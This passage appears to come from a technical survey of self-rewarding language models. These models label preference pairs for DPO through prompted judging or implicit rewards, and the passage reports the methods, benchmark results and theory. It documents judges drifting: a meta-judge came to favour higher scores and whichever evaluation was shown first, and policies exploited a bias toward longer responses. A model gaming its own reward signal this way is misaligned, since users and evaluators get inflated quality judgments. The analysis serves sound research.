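The scoring instructions tell the judge to add up points. A response earns one point for relevance, another for covering a substantial part of the question, and a third for answering its basic elements usefully. The fourth is for a clear, well-organised answer written from an AI assistant's perspective, and the fifth is for an expert answer tailored to the user. With these instructions, the model with no judging examples agreed with the human order on 65.1% of pairs, compared with only 26.6% with an older prompt that described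 five grades of quality and asked for one of them.

Fine-tuning on both sets produces a model called $M_1$. One round of self-rewarding then goes as follows.

1. A fixed Llama 2 chat model writes new prompts in the style of the seed examples.
2. $M_1$ writes four responses to each prompt.
3. $M_1$ scores each response three times, and the method averages the scores because they vary from one sample to the next.
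4. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one. If their scores are equal, the method drops the prompt.
5. $M_1$ trains on these pairs with DPO, which produces $M_2$.

If the four averages are 4.33, 4, 3.67 and 2.67, the pair consists of the responses that scored 4.33 and 2.67, and the other two go unused. $M_2$ then repeats the procedure to produce $M_3$. The first round yielded 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942. This is iterative DPO, so the judge changes only between rounds.

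The judging examples were necessary in practice. Without them, the model's scores clustered at 4 and most prompts ended in ties, which left 541 pairs for the first round and 429 for the second, and the resulting models improved much less. The rejected responses were also necessary. When the team replaced DPO with fine-tuning on 11,254 responses that had scored a perfect 5, the model won 29% of comparisons with the baseline and lost 30%.

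### What improved and what did not

The table shows the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 as judge, and how often each model's scores put a pair of responses in the same order as people did.

| Model | Win rate | Average response length (characters) | Judging accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on answering examples only | not reported | not reported | 65.1% |
| $M_1$ | 9.94% | 1,092 | 78.7% |
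| $M_2$ | 15.38% | 1,552 | 80.4% |
| $M_3$ | 20.44% | 2,552 | 81.7% |

In direct comparisons, GPT-4 preferred $M_2$ to $M_1$ by 55.5% to 11.7%, and $M_3$ to $M_2$ by 47.7% to 12.5%, with ties making up the rest. Length probably explains some of this, since $M_3$'s responses were more than twice as long as $M_1$'s and the win rates aren't adjusted for length. Human raters also favoured the later models in a blind check on 50 prompts, though the raters were the researchers themselves.

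Mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve on AlpacaEval. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of 10, the combined score for mathematics, coding and reasoning rose only from 3.83 to 4.17 between $M_1$ and $M_3$. Accuracy fell on several standard benchmarks, including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems (from 60.27% to 57.70%), and the harder ARC science questions (from 57.51% to 53.13%). Yuan and colleagues conclude that the method mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows. They also point out that the Open Assistant prompts contain few reasoning tasks, so the training may have taught the model little about them.

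### Can the judge improve along with the policy?

In RLHF, the reward model learns from a fixed set of human preferences and is then frozen, so it cannot improve as the policy does. Self-rewarding instead has the policy score its own responses, since scoring is just another instruction for a language model to follow. If training makes the policy better at following instructions in general, it should also make it a better judge, and its improved labels should then train a better policy.

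The accuracy figures give this argument some support. Judging accuracy rose by 3 points from $M_1$ to $M_3$, although the self-generated training data contained no examples of judging. But most of the improvement came from outside the loop, since training on the seed examples, which were filtered using human rankings, had already raised accuracy by 13.6 points.

The main objection is that a model will make the same mistakes when judging responses as when writing them. Suppose it has learned the wrong date for an event. If all four of its responses contain that date, choosing among them can't correct it. If one response happens to give the right date, the judge may mark it down, and DPO then makes the correct answer less likely. A separate judge also makes mistakes, but not necessarily the same ones. A judge's general preference for its own writing is less of a problem here, because the policy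 wrote both responses in each pair. The weak results in mathematics are consistent with the main objection, since a model that can't solve a problem will often struggle to recognise a correct solution, but the shortage of mathematics prompts could explain them equally well.

### Training one model to answer and to compare

The self-rewarding method labels responses in large batches, partly because its judge writes a justification for every score, which is slow. *Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) introduces Self-Judge, which reduces the verdict to one token. Self-Judge uses human preference pairs to fine-tune a single model both to write the chosen response and to name the better of two responses as "A" or "B". A one-token verdict is quick enough to obtain for every new pair during training, so the method is fully online. As in OAIF,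 the judge sees each pair in both orders and the method averages the probabilities.

Self-Judge uses a frozen copy of the starting model as its judge. DPO already keeps this copy in memory as the reference model, so also using it for labelling requires no more model memory than offline DPO. The drawback is that the judge does not improve between rounds.

Self-Judge, trained from Llama-2-7B on Anthropic's Helpfulness data, won 44.88% of AlpacaEval comparisons against text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Offline DPO won 35.14% and RLHF 33.46%. The team then varied only the learning strategy, keeping the same judge-trained model, to see how much the fresh responses contributed. Win rates were 28.57% with offline training, 32.03% with off-policy responses, and 44.88% with on-policy responses.

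Self-Judge's advantage over offline DPO nearly vanished when both were trained on UltraFeedback. Self-Judge won 80.75% of comparisons on AlpacaEval and offline DPO won 80.25%, although Self-Judge kept a small lead on MT-Bench. GPT-4 produced the labels in UltraFeedback and also judged AlpacaEval, so offline DPO learned directly from the judge's preferences, while Self-Judge learned from a small model that imitated them with 80.5% accuracy.

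Lee and colleagues also found that adding the answering task to the judging task raised the 7B model's judging accuracy from 66.49% to 68.32%, with a larger gain for a 13B model. This supports the idea that skill at one task transfers to the other. However, when they used the current policy as the judge during training instead of the frozen copy, the win rate fell slightly, from 44.88% to 42.38%. The difference may be noise, but it gives no evidence that a judge benefits from changing along with the policy.

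Self-Judge also needs far more human data than self-rewarding does. Its judging task used 43,835 labelled pairs from the Helpfulness data, and it can't start without a preference dataset or a stronger model to create one.

### Keeping the strength of a preference

Self-Judge, like OAIF, computes a probability for each verdict and then rounds it to a plain "chosen" or "rejected". Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Online Self-Preferring Language Models*, keep the probability as a soft label. Their method, OSP, also uses a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge. It reads the judge's probabilities for "A" and "B", as OAIF does, and converts them into a preference $p$ for the first response over the second. (This is the model's probability for a verdict. Other methods use its probabilities for the responses themselves.) The loss then compares $p$ with the preference $\hat p$ that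 the policy's implicit rewards predict:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OSP}} = -p\log\hat p - (1-p)\log(1-\hat p), \qquad \hat p = \sigma\big(\beta[\rho_\theta(y_1)-\rho_\theta(y_2)]\big).$$

With $p=1$ this is the ordinary DPO loss. Otherwise the size of the update is proportional to the gap between $\hat p$ and $p$, so a pair no longer changes the policy once the policy's implicit preference is as strong as the judge's.

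In the worked example from the first section, the policy's predicted preference was 0.574. DPO widens the margin between the two responses with a weight of 0.426, however weak the judge's preference is. If the judge's preference is 0.7, OSP widens the margin with a weight of 0.126 and stops when the prediction reaches 0.7. If the judge's preference is only 0.55, OSP narrows the margin slightly.

Soft labels also make it reasonable to train on near-ties. OSP samples several responses to each prompt and has the judge compare each with an empty response, which gives a rough ranking. It then pairs the best with the worst, the second best with the second worst, and so on. Six responses yield three pairs, ranging from clearly different to close in quality, without the fifteen comparisons needed to cover every possible pair.

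Zhai and colleagues ran most of their experiments on TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and repeated each run four times. On TL;DR summaries, a separate reward model gave OSP an average score of 2.97, compared with 2.78 for RLHF and 2.24 for offline DPO. On Helpfulness, which used a different scorer, OSP scored 0.958, RLHF 0.932 and offline DPO 0.896, which was below the starting model's 0.919.

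More surprisingly, OSP's scores stayed about the same when the human data was cut to 2%, even though the judge's accuracy fell from 71% to 62% on TL;DR and from 70% to 57% on Helpfulness. RLHF's score on TL;DR dropped to 1.82. Soft labels may be part of the reason, because a judge that is barely better than chance will often give probabilities near 0.5, and such labels hardly change the policy. Consistent with this, replacing the soft loss with DPO's in a test with 2% of the Helpfulness data made the policy overfit and lowered its scores. Soft labels only help in this way if the judge's probabilities are near 0.5 when it is wrong.

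A capable model may need no preference data. Mistral-7B-Instruct matched the human label on 67% of TL;DR pairs without extra training as a judge. After OSP training on 200 prompts with 21 responses each, the trained model wrote summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the original model's 95% of the time. However, the judge favoured longer responses, and the trained policies wrote longer ones.

### Judging the judgments

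Self-Judge and OSP freeze the judge. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) instead trains it directly, on the view that a judge that doesn't improve will soon limit the policy's progress. The same model has a third role as meta-judge, comparing evaluations.

In each round, Llama-3-8B-Instruct writes seven responses to a prompt and evaluates each of them eleven times with the five-point instructions. The average scores determine the response pair, much as in self-rewarding. For the response whose scores varied most, the model then compares the evaluations two at a time, in both orders, and picks the one that applies the instructions more accurately. No person checks these choices. They are used to rate every evaluation with the same kind of formula as chess ratings. The highest-rated evaluation becomes the chosen one and the lowest-rated the rejected one. DPO trains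 on the response pairs and the evaluation pairs together.

Wu and colleagues also tried to limit response length. When several responses scored close to the maximum for a prompt, they used the shortest as the preferred response, and when several scored close to the minimum, they used the longest as the rejected one. They applied the same rule to the self-rewarding baseline, so the table isolates the effect of training the judge. It shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

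| Round | Self-rewarding | Meta-Rewarding |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 25.47% | 25.47% |
| 1 | 26.93% | 27.85% |
| 2 | 30.38% | 32.66% |
| 3 | 34.87% | 35.45% |
| 4 | 35.49% | 39.44% |

Training the judge added about four points by the last round. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of more difficult prompts, the final scores were 29.1% with judge training and 27.3% without it, with margins of error of about two points each.

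The evidence that the judge itself improved is weaker. On 170 pairs of responses labelled by GPT-4, the final Meta-Rewarding model agreed with GPT-4 57.44% of the time, compared with 52.97% for the self-rewarding model. But the original Llama model, before any of this training, agreed 55.95% of the time, only two or three pairs fewer than the Meta-Rewarding model. When each model picked its own best and worst responses for GPT-4 to check, the two methods ended almost level, at 64.50% and 64.44%. Agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the gain did not last in later rounds.

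The meta-judge's behaviour is the most concrete evidence for the objection about shared errors. It preferred the evaluation with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. When two evaluations gave the same score, it chose the one shown first 48% of the time in the first round and 88% in the second. The judge learned from these choices, and its average score for responses from the original Llama model rose from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5. The method showed each pair in both orders, among other safeguards, but had no outside labels that could have revealed the drift. The team trained the judge only in the first two rounds, and named the bias towards the first position as an obstacle to further improvement in the third.

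### Judging mathematics one step at a time

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, address the failure in mathematics by changing what the judge looks at. A single score for a long solution says little about where it went wrong, and is hard to assign consistently. In a test with GPT-4o, its scores for whole solutions agreed with human evaluation 32% of the time, while its comparisons of individual steps agreed 88% of the time. (A choice between two steps is right half the time by chance, so the gap overstates the difference in difficulty.)

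Their model solves a problem step by step. At each point it writes six candidates for the next step and compares them in pairs. A candidate's score is the number of comparisons it wins. The best and worst candidates form a preference pair, and the solution continues from the best one. If all six score the same, the method goes back and discards the previous step. The DPO loss keeps its usual form, except that it compares the probabilities of two steps given the problem and the steps so far.

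The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math. $M_1$ is the model after fine-tuning on seed data. The baseline is ordinary self-rewarding, which scores whole solutions.

| Method and model size | $M_1$ | $M_2$ | $M_3$ | $M_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole solutions, 7B | 51.9% | 50.2% | 51.1% | 53.1% |
| Single steps, 7B | 51.3% | 53.8% | 54.2% | 55.7% |
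| Whole solutions, 72B | 57.1% | 58.7% | 58.5% | 55.8% |
| Single steps, 72B | 55.9% | 59.4% | 59.3% | 60.6% |

These averages give AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 the same weight as the other four benchmarks, although their scores fit test sets of only 30 and 40 problems. The 72B model trained on steps solved three more AIME problems and five more AMC problems at $M_4$ than at $M_1$, and those eight problems account for about four-fifths of its average gain. Three problems account for the baseline's decline. On the other four benchmarks, judging steps raised the 72B model's average by 1.3 points and judging whole solutions raised it by 0.2. For the 7B model, the gains were 2.6 and 0.9 points. Judging steps still produced larger gains, but its advantage is much smaller than in the overall averages.

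The judge did not improve during these rounds. The 72B model chose the better step 95.6% of the time at both $M_1$ and $M_4$, up from 73.4% before the seed training. That gain came from about 4,000 seed examples, which required OpenAI's o1 and a separate reward model trained to grade steps. The policy still improved, so an accurate judge can be enough for several rounds even if it stays the same.

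### How many rounds do the gains last?

The published runs are short. Yuan and colleagues trained two models with DPO after the seed stage and expected the improvement to level off eventually. In the self-rewarding baseline that Wu and colleagues ran, the second round added 3.5 points, the third 4.5 and the fourth only 0.6. Self-Judge's gains also shrank over repeated rounds, although its judging ability held steady.

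Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, looked for the cause by tracking the training pairs of Llama 3.1 8B over four rounds. They had GPT-4o-mini score both responses in each pair, so that the scoring scale would not change as the policy changed. The score gap between the chosen and rejected responses shrank by a factor of nine, and the model's internal representations of the two became more alike.

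Both responses come from the same policy, so each round that improves the policy also improves its worst responses. Wang and colleagues add that preference training makes a model's responses less varied, so the best and worst of a few responses differ less. The scoring scale makes this worse. Wu and colleagues noticed that scores gradually approached the maximum of five points, where further differences are hard to detect.

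Similar pairs also teach the policy less. The DPO gradient for a pair is

$$-\beta\,\big(1-\hat p\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big],$$

where $\hat p$ is the policy's predicted probability that the label is right. If the two responses were identical, the bracket would be exactly zero. Wang and colleagues prove that, under a smoothness assumption, the size of the bracket is at most a constant times the distance between the two internal representations. The factor in front can't compensate, because $1-\hat p$ is always below one. Labels probably get less reliable at the same time, since a judge has more trouble ordering two responses of nearly equal quality.

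The proposed remedy, Temporal Self-Rewarding, takes the two responses in each preference pair from different stages of training. The current model and the original fine-tuned model each write seven responses to a prompt, and the current model scores them all. The current model's best response becomes the chosen one. The lowest-scoring of all fourteen becomes the rejected one, which tends to come from the original model because its responses are weaker. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more responses to each prompt. The best of these replaces the chosen response if it scores higher. The current model then trains on the resulting pairs.

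Each round contains two DPO runs, so the team compared two rounds of this method with four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. On AlpacaEval 2.0, Llama 3.1 8B reached a win rate of 29.44%, against 19.69% for the baseline. On Arena-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B scored 34.4, against 21.5 for the baseline. The rejected responses are often out of date, so the policy spends part of its training learning to avoid mistakes it may no longer make. In these experiments, the benefit of the clearer contrast evidently outweighed this drawback. However, the method does not correct shared errors, because the policy still supplies every score.

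*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more hopeful theoretical view of repeated rounds. It proves that a single round's result depends critically on the quality of the initial model, but that this dependence shrinks exponentially as the rounds continue. The remaining error falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of samples. The researchers argue that self-rewarding succeeds because it steers the model towards internal stability and consistency. Consistency does not guarantee good labels, though. The meta-judge that favoured the higher score 98% of the time was very consistent, but the judge it trained became worse at telling good responses from better ones.

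## Can labels be read from the model's own probabilities?

The judges in the previous section all respond to a judging prompt, which small models often handle badly. A model trained with DPO can also score responses by its implicit reward, which depends on how much training has changed each response's probability. To label a new pair, developers calculate the reward for both responses and mark the one with the higher reward as chosen. This requires probabilities from the policy and the reference model, but no judging prompt or generated verdict.

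### Spreading a small set of labels

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Spread Preference Annotation*, start with a few labelled pairs and use the implicit reward to label responses to many new prompts. Their method, SPA, first trains a supervised fine-tuned model $\pi_{\text{init}}$ with ordinary DPO on the labelled seed pairs, which gives $\pi_0$. Round $i$ then goes as follows.

1. The latest model, $\pi_{i-1}$, writes two responses to each of a fresh set of prompts.
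2. SPA calculates the preference that the implicit rewards predict:

$$p_{i-1}(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_{i-1}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y_1\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{i-1}(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y_2\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

3. If the result is above 0.5, $y_1$ becomes the chosen response. Otherwise $y_2$ does.
4. The model trains on these pairs with DPO, using a frozen copy of $\pi_{i-1}$ as the reference model in the loss.

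The label depends only on the sign of the bracket. Suppose the latest model gives response A a log-probability of −40 and response B −50, while the initial model gave them −39 and −52. A is far more probable under both models, but training has lowered A's log-probability by 1 and raised B's by 2, so SPA labels B as preferred. With $\beta=0.1$, the predicted preference for B is 0.574.

The main experiments started with a fine-tuned Mistral-7B and a seed set of 2,000 pairs, or 3.3% of UltraFeedback. The three rounds used 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000 of the remaining prompts without their labels. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, although Kim and colleagues describe the seed labels as human. GPT-4 also judged the results, so the experiments test how well SPA extends GPT-4's preferences from the seed set to the other prompts.

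| Training | Labelled pairs behind it | Length-adjusted win rate | Unadjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | None | 7.58% | 4.72% |
| DPO on the seed set | 2,000 | 9.03% | 7.68% |
| Iterative DPO, prompted judge | 2,000 | 9.28% | 9.18% |
| Iterative DPO, PairRM (an external reward model) | About 500,000 | 11.87% | 9.46% |
| Offline DPO on all of UltraFeedback | About 60,000 | 11.75% | 10.03% |
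| SPA | 2,000 | 15.39% | 21.13% |

On AlpacaEval 2.0, SPA did better than offline DPO trained on thirty times as many labels. Its lead over PairRM was small after the first round and large after the second, which Kim and colleagues attribute to PairRM staying fixed while the policy's responses changed.

The unadjusted win rate overstates the improvement. After two rounds, SPA's responses averaged 2,749 characters, compared with 1,552 for the model trained on all the labels. In the third round, the unadjusted rate rose from 19.94% to 21.13% while the length-adjusted rate fell from 16.23% to 15.39%. SPA also helped less when the starting model was a capable assistant. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3, its length-adjusted rate was only about one point higher than that of DPO on the seed set. On MT-Bench, the Mistral model hardly improved at coding and got worse at mathematics.

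### Softening the doubtful labels

Some of these labels will be wrong, so SPA trains less firmly on the pairs where the policy is least confident. During training it calculates the policy's current preference $p_\theta$ for each label and flags the lowest 10%. For a flagged pair, the loss becomes

$$-(1-\alpha)\log p_\theta(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)-\alpha\log p_\theta(y_l\succ y_w\mid x),$$

with $\alpha=0.1$. This is a soft label of 0.9, like those in OSP, except that the value is the same for every flagged pair.

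The policy descends from the model that made the labels, so it is poorly placed to spot that model's mistakes. Kim and colleagues therefore calculate confidence from an imaginary, more strongly trained model. If $h_\theta$ and $h_{\text{ref}}$ are the scores that the policy and the reference model give to each possible next token, the imaginary model's scores are

$$h_{\tilde\theta}=(1+\lambda)h_\theta-\lambda h_{\text{ref}}.$$

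This continues in the direction training has already taken, and takes almost no extra computation because DPO computes both sets of scores anyway. $\lambda$ was 1/2 in the first round and was halved in each later round.

The refinement raised the length-adjusted win rate from 14.41% to 15.39%. That gain is hard to separate from chance, since SPA's two-round results ranged from 13.77% to 16.38% across different draws of 2,000 seed pairs. Most of SPA's improvement comes from the new pairs themselves.

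### Starting from a model that has finished DPO

*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to models already trained on a full preference dataset. Its method, DICE, samples 16 responses to each prompt and pairs the responses with the highest and lowest implicit rewards.

Used alone, the implicit reward strongly favoured long responses. In the first round, the chosen response was on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected one. DICE therefore subtracts a penalty from the reward for each character, and sets the penalty so that chosen and rejected responses have nearly equal average lengths. It also mixes in pairs from the original dataset to keep the model from forgetting what it learned from them.

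The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for two models already trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. Where two figures are given, they are for the first and second rounds.

| Further training | Zephyr-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.69% | 18.20% |
| More DPO on the old pairs | 13.40%, 4.96% | 20.22%, 21.04% |
| New pairs, model as prompted judge | 15.36%, 14.14% | 20.30%, 21.80% |
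| New pairs, DICE | 19.03%, 20.71% | 25.08%, 27.55% |

The length penalty produced most of the first-round gain. Zephyr reached 13.32% with neither the penalty nor the old pairs, 18.88% with the penalty alone, and 19.03% with both. The researchers chose to favour shorter responses, so DICE's labels don't reflect the model's preferences alone.

Chen and colleagues also checked 500 of DICE's pairs against GPT-4o. The implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of them, compared with 62.4% for a conventional reward model trained from the same starting model on the same data. This test favours the implicit reward, because DICE chose these pairs for their large gaps in length-adjusted implicit reward. Another scoring method could easily give the two responses in some of these pairs similar scores.

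### If the label is the policy's own preference, what does training add?

The obvious objection to both methods is that they are circular. If the model already favours a response, the label will favour it too, and training on that label then strengthens the preference.

In an idealised case, the objection is right. Suppose DPO on the original labels has produced the best policy for some reward $r$, so that $\pi_0\propto\pi_{\text{init}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. Now label unlimited new pairs at random, with the probabilities that the implicit reward predicts, and run DPO again from $\pi_0$ with the same $\beta$. The best policy is then

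$$\pi_1\;\propto\;\pi_0\cdot\frac{\pi_0}{\pi_{\text{init}}}\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{init}}\,e^{2r/\beta}.$$

Developers could have reached the same policy by halving $\beta$ in the first run. The second run has only pushed the policy further in the same direction, without adding any information about which responses are good.

Real training on a small seed set falls well short of this ideal. The 2,000 seed pairs shift the model's probabilities on other prompts only slightly. SPA uses the direction of that shift to create a full training signal on those prompts. If the direction is right more often than not, the model learns to apply the seed preferences where it previously applied them only weakly. This spreads the signal to new prompts, but the information still comes from the seed labels.

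Sharpening instead gives the label to whichever response is more probable under the model, with no comparison to an earlier model. In the example above, that would be A. The same calculation gives $\pi_1\propto\pi_0^{\,1+1/\beta}$, which has the same effect on whole responses as lowering the sampling temperature. At $\beta=0.1$ the exponent is 11, so a response that was twice as probable as another becomes about 2,000 times as probable.

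Sharpening can still be useful because it saves computing time when the model is in use. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, accept that a model can't create information it doesn't already have. Like Guo and colleagues, they start from the idea that judging an answer is often easier than writing one. A model could find its best answer by writing many and checking them all, but training on its own verdicts lets it give that answer at the first attempt.

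Kim and colleagues separated the two effects by starting from the same model after SPA's first round and training a second round with labels from different sources and without the refinement step.

| Labels for the second round | Length-adjusted win rate | Unadjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the second round | 10.57% | 11.89% |
| Probability alone, no reference model | 12.83% | 12.35% |
| PairRM | 13.57% | 13.72% |
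| Change since the previous model | 13.73% | 17.66% |
| Change since the initial model (SPA) | 15.08% | 19.56% |

Sharpening raised the length-adjusted rate by 2.3 points, and SPA's labels raised it by 4.5. After two rounds, SPA's lead over DPO on the seed set alone was 2.5 points with 0.8% of UltraFeedback's labels and 7.2 points with 3.3%, but it was no larger with 10%. If SPA had only been sharpening the model's existing preferences, more seed labels should have made little difference to that lead.

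SPA also worked to some extent without seed labels. Kim and colleagues used Mistral's instruction-tuned model as $\pi_0$ and its base model as the reference, and the length-adjusted rate rose from 10.14% to 11.59%. The implicit reward in this setup measured what instruction tuning had changed, so SPA was spreading the effects of that earlier training.

How far a signal can spread depends on what the model has learned from the seed labels. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares implicit reward models with ordinary ones, which add a scoring layer to the same language model and can use the same training data and loss. It traces the implicit models' weakness on unfamiliar data, mentioned in the first section, to their heavier reliance on superficial cues in individual tokens. A model that has learned to favour certain phrases will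 spread that habit as readily as a real preference for better answers. DICE compared favourably with an ordinary reward model, but that comparison used the policy's own responses to familiar prompts, so it doesn't refute the finding about unfamiliar data.

Chen and colleagues saw no improvement beyond three rounds of this process, and they warn that a model trained only on its own labels may keep reinforcing its current beliefs.

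### What the theory guarantees

In their theory of repeated self-rewarding, discussed in the previous section, Fu and colleagues define the reward as $r_t(y\mid x)=\log\pi_t(y\mid x)$, the response's log-probability under the current model. This reward doesn't include a reference model, so the theory describes sharpening. Each round samples $n$ pairs of responses from the current model, then trains the next model to fit the difference in reward within each pair, using a squared-error version of the DPO loss.

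The starting model enters through a quantity called the policy condition number,

$$\kappa_0=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_0(y_0^*(x)\mid x)}\right],$$

where $y_0^*(x)$ is the starting model's most probable response to prompt $x$. If that response has a probability of 0.5 on every prompt, $\kappa_0$ is 2. If it has a probability of 0.001, $\kappa_0$ is 1,000. For a single round, Fu and colleagues prove that there are hard cases in which every algorithm fails on a share of prompts of at least the order of $\sqrt{\kappa_0\log|\Pi|/n}$. Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training could produce, and failure means that the new model gives its own favourite response a probability of at most one half.

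The result for $T$ rounds rests on three main assumptions. The best policy for the training objective must be among those that training can produce. The most probable response must have a probability of at least $c>0$ on every prompt and in every round. And its log-probability must exceed the runner-up's by at least $\gamma>0$. Let $F_T$ be the share of prompts on which the final model gives its own favourite response a probability of no more than $1-\delta$, and so isn't nearly certain of it. If the penalty for drifting is also weak enough, then with high probability and up to logarithmic factors,

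$$F_T\lesssim\frac{A+B_T}{\gamma\delta\sqrt n},\qquad A=c^{-1/2},\qquad B_T=\kappa_0^{1/2}\,(1+\sqrt{nc})^{-(T-1)/2}.$$

The starting model's influence is in $B_T$, which shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, while $A$ stays the same. Fu and colleagues argue that this is why self-rewarding can recover from a poor start.

The definitions weaken that conclusion. The minimum $c$ covers all rounds, including the starting model, so $\kappa_0$ can't be larger than $1/c$. The term that shrinks is therefore never larger than the term that stays, so extra rounds can at most halve the bound. The bound is also very loose for long text. If a model's most probable 200-token response has a probability of 0.9 at each token, the whole response has a probability of about $7\times10^{-10}$. Even with $\gamma\delta=1$, the bound would be uninformative until $n$ exceeded a billion pairs per round.

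A more basic limit is that the theorem measures success by how certain the final model is of its most probable response, so a model that becomes certain of a wrong date meets the condition. The guarantee doesn't automatically extend to a prompted judge, such as the one in self-rewarding language models, because a written score may not rise and fall with the response's probability. It also doesn't directly cover SPA or DICE, since both measure a change in probability.

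### When the prompted judge and the implicit reward disagree

A model trained by self-rewarding can label a pair with either a prompted verdict or its implicit reward. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, trained Mistral-7B this way and compared the two methods. The labels disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs in each of the three rounds.

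Two labellers would disagree about half the time if they were unrelated or if one of them was guessing. The more likely explanation here is that the judge was guessing. On RewardBench, a public set of pairs with known labels, the Mistral-7B judge was right about 50% of the time, and the implicit reward did better.

Zhou and colleagues propose Self-Consistent Internal Rewards (SCIR), which trains the two labellers to agree. At each step, SCIR calculates the implicit reward's preference $P$ and the judge's preference $Q$, averaging $Q$ over two prompts and both orders of the responses. The consistency loss is

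$$\mathbb{1}[P>\tau]\big(\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\bar P)+H(Q)\big)+\mathbb{1}[Q>\tau]\big(\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\bar Q)+H(P)\big).$$

The bars mark values that training treats as constants. When one labeller gives either response a probability above $\tau=0.7$, the loss pulls the other labeller's prediction towards that probability. The entropy terms $H$ favour confident predictions, which prevents both labellers from predicting 0.5 for every pair. The DPO loss then applies only to pairs on which both labellers choose the same response.

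Agreement is informative if the labellers make independent mistakes. If one is right with probability $a$ and the other with probability $b$, a label they agree on is right with probability

$$\frac{ab}{ab+(1-a)(1-b)}.$$

If two judges are right 70% and 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the labels they agree on are right about 78% of the time. If the second judge is only guessing, that figure stays at 70%, and requiring agreement discards half the pairs without improving accuracy. Training the two judges to agree also makes their errors less independent, and they could converge on the same mistake. That doesn't seem to have happened with Mistral-7B-Instruct, where accuracy on the agreed RewardBench pairs rose over the rounds, whereas it fell under ordinary self-rewarding.

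The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for Mistral-7B.

| Source of labels | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | 10.65% | 12.58% | 11.37% | 10.74% |
| Implicit reward | 10.66% | 10.43% | 12.52% | 14.15% |
| External reward model (Skywork-Reward) | 10.18% | 12.09% | 14.09% | 15.91% |
| SCIR | 10.81% | 14.51% | 18.49% | 24.92% |

SCIR's lead is large, but it's unclear which part of the method produces it. Leaving out the consistency loss in the third round lowered the result to 22.69%, and leaving out the DPO loss on agreed pairs instead lowered it to 22.43%. Both results are still well above the other methods, though the first two rounds had used the full method in each case. Zhou and colleagues explain the second result by saying that the consistency loss also adjusts the implicit reward, so it partly substitutes for the DPO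 loss. Accuracy on GSM8K stayed at about 36%.

### Discounting labels that successive models dispute

*CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) instead compares the implicit rewards of two successive models. If two responses are about equally good, small changes in the model may reverse their ranking from one round to the next, so a label that reverses deserves less trust.

In each round, the current model writes five responses to a prompt. CREAM ranks them by the current model's implicit reward and again by the previous model's. The agreement between the rankings is Kendall's tau, the share of response pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. CREAM rescales it to $C=(\tau+1)/2$ and averages $C$ over all prompts. The loss for the best response $y^+$ and the worst response $y^-$ is then

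$$C\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y^+,y^-)+(1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y^-,y^+).$$

Five responses form ten pairs. If the two models order eight of those pairs the same way on a typical prompt, $\tau$ is 0.6 and $C$ is 0.8, so every label in that round becomes a soft label of 0.8. Because of the averaging, CREAM lowers confidence in every pair in the round equally, whether or not the two models disagree on it.

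Wang and colleagues tested CREAM on GSM8K and four sets of multiple-choice questions, using training prompts from the same tasks. The table gives average accuracy for two models of about seven billion parameters each after the first and second rounds.

| Source of labels | Llama-2 (49.35% before) | Llama-3 (80.24% before) |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward, hard labels | 48.00%, 40.08% | 80.99%, 80.71% |
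| Implicit reward, best fixed value of $C$ | 48.22%, 49.95% | 80.89%, 81.29% |
| CREAM | 48.83%, 50.51% | 81.72%, 83.37% |
| External reward model with the tasks' answers | 58.86%, 59.35% | 83.09%, 82.12% |

With hard labels, Llama-2 lost nine points in two rounds. CREAM prevented this collapse, but softening the labels by a fixed amount also did, and finished only half a point behind. For Llama-2, softening the labels seems to matter much more than measuring how far the two models agree. For Llama-3, measuring agreement added about two points. The external reward model's nine-point lead on Llama-2 shows how much the weaker model would have gained from better labels.

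Agreement between successive models is also an imperfect sign of accuracy, because a model that changes little will agree with its predecessor whether or not both are right. Soft labels themselves make the model change less. Under CREAM, Llama-3's consistency rate rose from 0.73 to 0.92 between the first and second rounds of preference training, so a further round would hardly have softened the labels. Wang and colleagues report that ranking accuracy never exceeded 70%.

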